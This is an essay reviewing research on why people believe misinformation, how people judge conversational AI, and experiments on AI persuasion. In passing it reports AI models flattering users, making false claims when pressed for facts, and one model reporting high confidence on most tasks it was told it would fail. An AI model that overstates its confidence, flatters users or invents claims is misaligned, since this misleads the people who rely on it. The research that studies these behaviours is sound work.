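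Williams also cites a 2017 experiment in which Jeremy Frimer and colleagues offered people a chance to win more money if they read political opinions they disagreed with. Nearly two thirds declined. This suggests that people will give up a chance at more money to protect their beliefs, though they may only have wanted to avoid irritation. In another study he cites, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2020) found that people who accepted a correction of a claim that favoured their party did not support the party any less. Williams takes this as a sign that the claim had only justified a choice they had already made. But a voter with twenty reasons to support a candidate could also sensibly continue that support after giving up one of them.

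### Other explanations

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand think that people spread falsehoods largely because they are not thinking about accuracy. In a 2021 study with colleagues, participants were fairly good at judging which headlines were true, but a headline's truth had little effect on whether they said they would share it. When they had to judge each headline's accuracy first, they shared fewer false ones. The researchers estimated that about half of the sharing of false headlines came from inattention, a third from honest mistakes, and only 16 per cent from people sharing headlines they thought were false.

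That counts against the idea that people mostly spread falsehoods out of loyalty, although wishful thinking may cause some of the honest mistakes. The experiment also showed everyone the same headlines, so it is weak evidence about the small minority who seek such headlines out.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that people who hold false beliefs are often reasoning well. Nobody can check a vaccine's safety alone, so everyone relies on people they trust, and some of those people are wrong. A mother who refuses a vaccine on her friends' advice may be following the same rule as one who accepts it. Levy's explanation is hard to separate from Williams's, because people may choose whom to trust partly by whose conclusions they like. For example, Williams points out that Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversal on trade under Donald Trump, while right-wing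 media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. He infers that these voters wanted to believe their side deserved to win. Levy could reply that they simply followed leaders they trusted.

People who want only the truth can also look biased if they start from different beliefs. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, 1,111 Americans interpreted a table of figures. When the table supposedly showed the results of a skin cream, those who were better with numbers read it more accurately. When the same figures supposedly showed the effects of a gun ban, the participants who were best with numbers disagreed most along party lines. Kahan concluded that these participants were using their skill to protect their group's position.

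James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019), writing about similar research on climate change, pointed out that different starting beliefs could produce the same pattern. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that gun bans reduce crime, and Bob is only 10 per cent sure. Both read a study which finds that they don't, and both think that such studies are right 80 per cent of the time. By the rules of probability, Ann should now be 69 per cent sure and Bob 3 per cent:

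Ann: (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

Bob: (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.03

Ann therefore thinks the study is probably wrong, while Bob is nearly certain it is right. She has reasoned exactly as Bob has, though an observer might accuse her of defending her side.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the two explanations by measuring what people believed about an issue before showing them any evidence. Party identity still affected how participants judged the evidence, but better reasoners gave more weight to their earlier beliefs, not to their party. Identity therefore seems to bias people, but there is much weaker support for Kahan's most striking claim, that it biases skilled reasoners the most.

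### Whether more falsehood means more believers

If demand limits how far misinformation spreads, cheap AI-written falsehoods should change little. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that extra misinformation would spread further only if people wanted more than they could already find. They saw no sign of such unmet demand. The internet already offers more misinformation than anyone reads, most of it free, and the average user consumes very little. Supply also doesn't explain why conspiracy theories, which are available everywhere online, are more popular in more corrupt countries.

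Their reply to the worry that AI will make falsehoods more appealing is partly arithmetical. Mercier puts fake news at 2 or 3 per cent of the news that circulates on social networks. If the share were 2 per cent and AI doubled the appeal of fake news but not of reliable news, the share would rise to about 4 per cent. The appeal would have to increase 49-fold for people to see as much fake news as reliable news. The three researchers cautioned that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each story does. Fabricated news played a part in the British riots of 2024, for example, without needing to outnumber reliable news.

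The 2024 elections mostly supported this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* reports that half of the known uses of AI in that year's campaigns were not deceptive, and that campaigners could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) repeated that demand drives the consumption of misinformation, and called this perhaps the most important lesson of the research.

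They also conceded that conversations with language models can change people's opinions considerably, and that a model can pick out true facts to support a dubious position. They assumed that cheaper production would help dishonest publishers more than honest ones, who have reputations to protect, and accepted that AI content might have more influence where people can find little else on a subject. But they expected people to discount AI systems that disagree with them, as conspiracy theorists already discount Wikipedia. Simon has since put more weight on the difficulty of getting anyone's attention. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* ranks AI persuasion well below elected leaders who flout the law.

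Other researchers are more worried. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Pennycook and Rand, argues that AI threatens humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs.

The argument about supply is most convincing for articles and videos that people have to find and choose to read or watch. It is less convincing for an assistant that people already consult every day about other things.

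### Reasons made to order

Demand for disinformation may also grow with its supply. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* describes a model by the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which polarised audiences look for content that confirms their views, and cheap disinformation earns money by meeting that demand. Quality newspapers then go out of business, which leaves audiences more polarised and more eager for disinformation.

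Williams's own theory suggests another way AI could matter. He lists two limits on the supply of rationalizations. Good ones are hard to produce, and producers need time to build a reputation. Language models have nearly removed the first limit. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the host asked whether AI might therefore drive groups apart by justifying ever more detailed and unusual beliefs. Williams was not very worried. He said people want reasons they can use on others, so they have little wish to isolate themselves with beliefs nobody else shares. Mercier made a related point to 80,000 Hours. He said people enjoy passing on what they read, and an argument that convinces only one person is no use for that.

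These replies work well for political beliefs, which people need others to share, but less well for private ones. Williams (2022) gives the example of an addict who would like to believe they have no drug problem. The addict has to make up the excuses, since nobody can earn a living by supplying them to one person. An AI assistant can supply them at almost no cost. If Marta asks her assistant for reasons to keep her boiler, it can give her eight in a few seconds, all fitted to her house and perhaps all accurate. Because it has been right about her bills for years, it already has the reputation that new producers lack.

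Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this demand. The eleven AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they rated its answers more highly. Newer models may flatter less, but people's liking for it has probably not changed as fast.

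People are also least vigilant against falsehoods they want to believe. Mercier notes, in a passage that Williams quotes, that people need to examine a justification only superficially when they have already made up their minds. A persuader who knows what Marta wants can therefore choose which excuse to give her. Mercier thinks that marketing affects which remedy sick people buy more than whether they look for one, but influencing that choice would be enough for a company that sells one of the remedies.

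### What evidence should do to a wanted belief

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that arguments will not change a belief that people did not adopt because of arguments. People who joined a cult for friendship and status need to find those things elsewhere. On this view, refuting a falsehood would probably make people drop that claim but keep the conclusion it supported. The people who gain most from a belief would probably change their minds least, and few of them would volunteer to hear the evidence.

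The rationalization constraint complicates this prediction. Williams cites an experiment by David Redlawsk and colleagues (2010) which suggests that people give up even a favoured opinion once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. So evidence might work if it left the believer with no usable reason for the belief. The account could then explain any result, because its defenders could attribute the evidence's failure to demand and its success to the constraint. To avoid this, they have to predict what happens next. If people still want the belief, it should recover once somebody offers them a new reason.

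| Why the false belief persists | When evidence should work best | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People want it | When it leaves them no usable reason, or they gain little from the belief | The belief recovers when they find new reasons |
| They are not thinking about accuracy | When something prompts them to think about it | The effect fades as they forget the prompt |
| They trust bad sources | When it comes from a source they trust | The change lasts unless their other sources contradict it |
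| They started from different beliefs | When it is strong and they think it reliable | The change lasts, and stronger evidence produces more of it |

Conspiracy theories are a good test of these predictions because committed believers are among the keenest consumers of misinformation. If a conversation with an AI system reduced their belief for months, even though they could still find all the old arguments online, demand for misinformation would explain less than Mercier and Williams suppose.

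## The case that conversational AI removes the signs people judge by

Even if Marta is looking for a reason to keep her boiler, she has to decide whose reasons to accept, partly by judging the source. Mercier expects people to judge sources fairly well. Maynard and Kubsch suspect that people judge badly when the source is conversational AI, even though their judgment works as it always has and the AI may not be misleading anyone on purpose.

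They start from the premise that people judge a speaker by signs such as fluency, confidence, warmth and having nothing to gain. Maynard adds that people provisionally accept a source that gives them no reason for doubt, an idea similar to Levine's truth-default theory.

The argument also assumes that these signs are informative in people. If Marta's neighbour talks fluently about refrigerants, he has probably worked with them, because someone who hadn't would hesitate. Answering her questions patiently takes up his evening, and if he is confident and wrong, she will tell the other neighbours. Kubsch accepts Mercier's view that people are hard to deceive, but only when the speaker is human, because human speakers have reputations to lose and interests that others can weigh, and they eventually suffer for unjustified confidence.

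Finally, Maynard and Kubsch argue that an AI shows the same signs without the qualities they indicate in a person. A language model writes by predicting likely next words, so its prose is as smooth when it is false as when it is true. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards answers people like to read. Maynard cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

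Maynard calls an AI's fluency, helpfulness and apparent disinterest "honest non-signals". They are real features of the system, but they do not indicate knowledge or goodwill as they would in a person. Someone who judges an AI as they would judge a neighbour can therefore reach the wrong conclusion using a method that is normally reliable.

One objection is that people already discount talk that takes no effort, such as advertising. Maynard replies that they know anyone can call a product "the best" and that the advertiser obviously wants their money. When the energy company's assistant writes Marta three paragraphs about her own house, they seem to come from expertise and attention, and she sees no salesman. The company does have an interest in what she buys, but the usual sign of that interest is missing.

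Kubsch thinks that people who talk to an AI have almost no source to judge. Someone who doubts a person's claim can ask who first made it and how that person knew, but a model draws on more sources than it can name. When it gives references, a fabricated one looks just like a real one. Kubsch suggests that readers then imagine an expert behind the prose, based on their own idea of how experts sound. Magnus reached a related conclusion in *On trusting chatbots* (2024), which reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for those strategies.

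Marta may also ask the AI to do the checking, for instance by asking whether she should believe a boiler company's leaflet. Kubsch points out that asking a second AI to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because she still has to decide whether to believe the second.

Much of this is hypothesis. Maynard says that direct tests "remain to be conducted" and excludes deliberate manipulation from the argument. Kubsch, who writes about science education, cites good evidence that students learn less when an AI does their thinking, but acknowledges that nobody has measured students' vigilance when the AI is confidently wrong.

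### Evidence on confidence, warmth and disinterest

Some experiments examine individual signs. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or the phrase "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

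Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence sign averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. An arbitrary sign therefore affected ratings as much as the truth did, as the mismatch argument predicts. But the effect was small, and even wrong answers with a low-confidence sign got fairly high ratings. Much of people's readiness to believe must have come from something else, perhaps the prose or a general expectation that chatbots are right.

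The evidence on warmth is weaker. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult quiz questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants whose chatbot was friendly, praising the question and using emojis, agreed with its wrong answers more often than those whose chatbot was neutral. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, right or wrong.

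In a second experiment, warmth made an AI assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in Britain about a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for an invented city. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Adding warmth alone reduced its persuasive effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, and had no detectable effect on trust. However, participants rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm, so the experiment compared some warmth with more warmth.

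In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. This shows that an AI without any special charm can turn people against expert advice on a subject they know nothing about. It doesn't show that anyone was misled, because the scenario had no correct answer.

As for disinterest, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that when people see explicit signs of a profit motive, they may pay less for a product an AI recommends than for one a person recommends. People can evidently be wary of an AI's motives when they notice them. This fits Maynard's explanation that the problem is a missing sign, and it suggests that making the motive visible could help.

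### Who pays when an AI misleads someone

The lying neighbour in the earlier example had to stop once listeners caught a quarter of his lies, because exposure hurt him. If exposure costs the speaker nothing, a lie that gains 3 when it succeeds brings an average of

3(1 − *c*)

where *c* is the share of lies that listeners catch. This is above zero unless they catch every lie. If an honest answer would have earned 1, lying remains the better choice until they catch two thirds.

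A language model loses nothing when a user discovers that it was wrong, but the company that built it and the company that uses it can lose customers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who learned that the chatbot had been wrong lowered their trust in it by about 1.4 points out of 5. The drop was larger when the chatbot had seemed confident. This penalty depends on people finding out about the error.

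A large company is also more likely than a neighbour to be caught lying. Suppose its assistant tells the same lie to 100,000 customers, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering it and going public. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. But by then the company may have profited from thousands of sales, so the risk of being caught deters it only if the penalty exceeds all those profits. An assistant that misled each customer in a different way would also leave less of a pattern to notice.

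Users who discover that an AI has told them something false may not penalise it if the falsehood looks like an honest mistake. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The AI knows how likely it is to succeed and reports either high or low confidence. A user who believes these reports are honest will attribute a failure to bad luck, so the AI can exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. Fully honest reporting is therefore not a stable outcome in the model. The researchers also put a real language model in this position and told it which tasks it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of those tasks. This result shows that such incentives can produce exaggerated confidence, but it does not measure how often commercial systems face them.

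Some of the damage to trust also falls on other companies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who had talked to a manipulative AI and then learned about the manipulation trusted AI in general less than before. If customers blame all AI for what one assistant did, its owner bears only part of the loss and honest competitors bear the rest.

Legal liability is another possible penalty. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's 2025 suit against Meta, which alleged that Meta's AI had falsely said he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. But defamation law protects people from falsehoods about themselves. If an assistant misled Marta about refrigerants, she would need some other legal claim, such as one for misleading sales practices.

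Competition could reward accuracy if customers could recognise it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models two speakers who each want a judge to think they are the expert, and applies the model to chatbot training in which people compare two answers. If the judge picks at random whenever she cannot tell who is more expert, the speakers have a reason to pander to her. Competition may then reward sounding right more than accuracy, though the model also implies that the judge's method of choosing matters.

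Developers can therefore face penalties when their AI misleads people. The penalties are probably large for a blatant falsehood that journalists can check, and small for a plausible one that its victims never discover. None of this research measures how much business developers lose over false answers.

### What defenders of vigilance can reply

People can check what an AI tells them even if they cannot judge the source. If the assistant told Marta that heat pumps run on petrol, its fluency wouldn't convince her. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people realised they were talking to an AI. The arguments seem to have mattered more than who or what was making them.

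Kubsch agrees that readers automatically compare claims with what they know, but thinks a confident answer can override the doubt this raises. Suppose a student asks why a ball bounces lower each time, and an AI answers, in the language of the "work-energy theorem", that gravity uses up some of the ball's energy on the way up. The student knows enough to reject this, since gravity returns that energy on the way down, but may assume the answer is right because it uses technical terms. Kubsch's example illustrates how this could happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

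People can also learn new signs. Maynard concedes that they learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century and might adapt to AI just as quickly. Chatbots' errors give them plenty to learn from. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users, and 81 per cent said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month. Kubsch cites a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which people preferred a confident witness until an error showed that the confidence was unjustified, and then preferred a witness whose confidence matched their accuracy.

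People can learn only from signs that differ between true and false answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their suspicion protected them from some errors, but overall they were slightly less accurate.

This is also why it is only partly reassuring that many people already distrust AI. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some participants trusted AI less because it lacked empathy and accountability, which are the absences Maynard fears people will miss. Others trusted AI as much as human professionals, or more. *The Decision to Verify* found a similar split in behaviour. Of its 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI on every question and 63 never did. People who constantly distrust AI are harder to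 mislead, but they are being suspicious rather than vigilant.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are confident they would notice a problem. The evidence conflicts. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who said they knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. But in *Personalized to Persuade*, those who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant against the experts. Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which may partly measure confidence.

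### Observations that would favour each side

If AI removes the signs people judge by, true claims should have less of an advantage over false ones when an AI makes them than when a person does. If people judge claims mainly by their content, or have already learned to judge what AI says, the advantage should be about the same whether an AI or a person makes the claims.

The closest test so far favours the mismatch argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an experiment in which either a language model or another person tried to change participants' answers. True claims had the clearest advantage when the persuader was human, and human persuaders did worst when they argued for false claims that they themselves thought were false. This fits the idea that people reveal their doubts and AI does not. But people may also be worse than language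 models at inventing arguments for false claims, in which case participants were responding to the arguments and not to signs of doubt.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having people and an AI present the same arguments and varying only the delivery. Maynard suggests adding hesitation and expressions of uncertainty to an AI's answers. If hesitation made people doubt true and false answers equally, delivery would affect what they believe but would not help them tell true from false. If it had little effect on either, the arguments would probably account for most of the AI's persuasiveness.

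Kubsch proposes a more direct test of the remaining defence, people's own knowledge. Students would work with an AI partner whose answers contained planted errors, each contradicting something the student had already shown they knew. Nobody would ask them to look for mistakes. If they missed many of the errors, fluent prose would be misleading them despite knowledge that should have protected them. If they caught most, the mismatch argument would apply mainly to subjects people know too little about to check the AI's answers.

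## Whether conversation succeeds where broadcast messages fail

If Marta reads in a leaflet that heat pumps are cheap to run, she may think of her draughty windows and stop reading. The energy company's assistant can ask about the windows, answer her objection and try another argument if the first one doesn't persuade her. Its questions also keep her in the conversation.

It is less obvious that conversation should work on a vigilant listener. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) discusses a psychological theory called the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people who think hard about a message judge its arguments, while people who give it little thought rely on cues such as who is speaking. If conversation makes people think harder, it should change their minds more, and for longer. But thinking harder also helps people come up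 with counterarguments. Mercier would expect conversation to make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so.

### Evidence from before 2025

In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published an experiment in which canvassers in Miami talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. Compared with voters who talked with canvassers about recycling, these voters became warmer towards transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. But Broockman and Kalla later found that canvassing for candidates shortly before a general election had almost no effect, so having a conversation is not enough by itself to persuade people.

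In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known early experiment with AI. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, then rebutted their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later, which counts against the demand-side account. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) cite later variants which found that relevant facts and evidence mattered most. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI can also use conversation to spread conspiracy theories.

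### Conversation against a written message

The largest direct comparison is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some participants talked with a model, for nine minutes on average, while others read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41 per cent more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52 per cent more).

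Those figures reflect two advantages of conversation. People could object and get an answer, but they also read much more than the leaflet's 200 words. A longer leaflet might have closed part of the gap.

Argyle and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 did not clearly persuade people more than a generic message did. In May 2024 they had the model try to persuade 3,681 Americans about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a single message, while others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Every version moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

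The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. If conversation had been 41 per cent more persuasive than a message with an effect of 3 points, the difference would have been about 1.2 points, which their experiments could easily have missed. Tadepalli also describes a 2025 pooled analysis of seven studies, in which the main reasons results varied included the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a one-off message.

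Costello, Rabb and colleagues compared conversation with a plain list of facts. They recruited Americans who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and ran each experiment within two weeks of the event. Participants talked with a model that tried to change their minds, read a list of what was known so far, or talked with a model about something else. On a 100-point scale, the persuasive conversation reduced belief in the participant's own theory by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The list reduced belief by only about a point more than the unrelated conversation did.

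The list contained no argument and could not be tailored to the particular theory each person had in mind. In the Trump experiment, almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the model had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on asking questions, recommending good sources and pointing out that it was too early to know. This approach still worked, which suggests that conversation can do more than deliver information.

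Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared some of them with real campaign advertisements. One issue was whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A conversation raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The conversation again delivered more content, since the chatbot typically wrote 614 words and the participant 68.

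Spoken conversation can persuade too. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, Busby and colleagues (2026) had AI agents telephone 4,300 Americans and argue about government spending. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, the calls lasted two or three minutes and on average moved opinions towards the AI's side, and participants knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI. The experiment compared voices, so it cannot show whether a call persuades better than a written message. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall, though female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that people changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor.

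### Personalization

Many people feared that AI would persuade by fitting its message to each person's age, politics and personality. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) explains that this approach, often called microtargeting, assumes that different kinds of people respond differently to the same message. With a language model, people no longer have to write thousands of versions themselves.

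Tailoring messages to the reader has produced only small gains in persuasion. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much larger and could detect a smaller effect. Models without information about the participant had an effect of 8.5 points, and models with it, including in some versions the participant's own explanation of their views, were 0.43 points more persuasive.

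*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American presidential race, chatbots moved people only a few points towards the candidate they opposed. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025). The effect depended heavily on the chatbots' use of facts and little on personalization.

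These experiments tested whether it helps to know what sort of person the listener is. They did not isolate the effect of answering objections the listener has just made, because the models could do that in every conversation. The models also had nothing like three years of Marta's gas bills, which would let an assistant make arguments relevant only to her.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

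If conversation is what matters, a skilled human should be as persuasive as an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests this and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It is the revised version of the study mentioned earlier for its charity donations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

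The researchers looked for humans who could win. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The third group were canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

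| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, no human in the first two experiments had a larger effect than the AI. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

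The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. On average, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had chatted about something non-political, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

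Canvassers don't usually work by typing to strangers, and the website stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text. The experiments therefore show that AI beats skilled people in live written conversation. How it would compare with a friend, a doctor or a canvasser at the door remains unknown.

### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to about the debaters' message length and response time. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

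The restricted AI also made fewer fact-checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. Across 13 groups of conversations, with human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

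That last figure describes group averages, so it is little evidence of why a particular person changed their mind. The restriction also changed several things at once. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply has more time to think of counterarguments than someone facing 300 new words. The number of claims also cannot fully explain the results. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a new total of between four and five. They still tied with an AI that made 12, so it seems that either each of their claims was more persuasive or something other than claims helped them.

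The earlier experiments also linked factual claims to persuasion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to imitate the doorstep conversations that had worked in Miami did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots were less persuasive when they could not use facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on that work, reports that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies.

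Chen and colleagues' results fit this less well. They used the same fact-heavy instructions and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations in which the model cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which it urged people to act, such as by signing a petition, were considerably more persuasive. These are only correlations, and a model may suggest a petition because the person already sounds convinced. Rating how prominently a model cites evidence is also different from counting its claims. Still, the results suggest that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

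### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

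Most of the decline in persuasion may happen early. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 experiment lasted longer, perhaps because the model had rebutted the reasons people gave for those beliefs, while people keep hearing new arguments about policy from both sides.

Effects on related beliefs are less consistent. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman at his golf course. People who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking model had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The conversations in the Kirk experiment, however, had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan.

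In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found little sign that talking to an AI every day renews a fading persuasive effect in ordinary use.

### Whether people weigh the claims or count them

Hackenburg and colleagues give three reasons why more claims might persuade people more. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two could happen even with vigilant listeners, who would still be judging each claim, but people who only count claims are hardly judging them.

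The experiments cannot separate these explanations, but some results suggest that people do more than count claims. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the humans did. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed with little thought do not last, so the AI's effect should have faded faster if its claims had merely overwhelmed people. A direct test would add weak or irrelevant claims to a good argument, which should make it more convincing to people who count claims but not to people who weigh them.

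Participants were much worse at noticing whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion, and with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate claims were.

This is a serious failure, but it doesn't prove that people ignore what they read. Suppose the assistant tells Marta that heat pumps halve the bills in houses like hers. She can see that this would be a good reason to buy one if it were true, but she doesn't have the figures to tell whether it is. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, she would also have only about 23 seconds to check each one.

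Pressing a model to make more claims can lead it to make false ones. In the 2025 experiments, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. Rand, who worked on that study, told Science News that a model that needs enough facts will "run out of good ones". The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one given ordinary instructions to use facts.

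Even if every claim were true, the number of them would mislead people who judge an AI as they would judge a neighbour. Suppose a neighbour with a good case can think of a dozen supporting facts 90 per cent of the time, and a neighbour with a bad case only 30 per cent of the time. If Marta starts out undecided, hearing a dozen facts should make her 75 per cent sure:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

An AI that can always find a dozen facts for either side should leave her where she started:

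1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

The individual facts may still be good evidence, but their number no longer indicates how strong the case is. Maynard describes this kind of lost sign. To allow for it, Marta would have to ask what the assistant had left out and who had chosen the side it argued.

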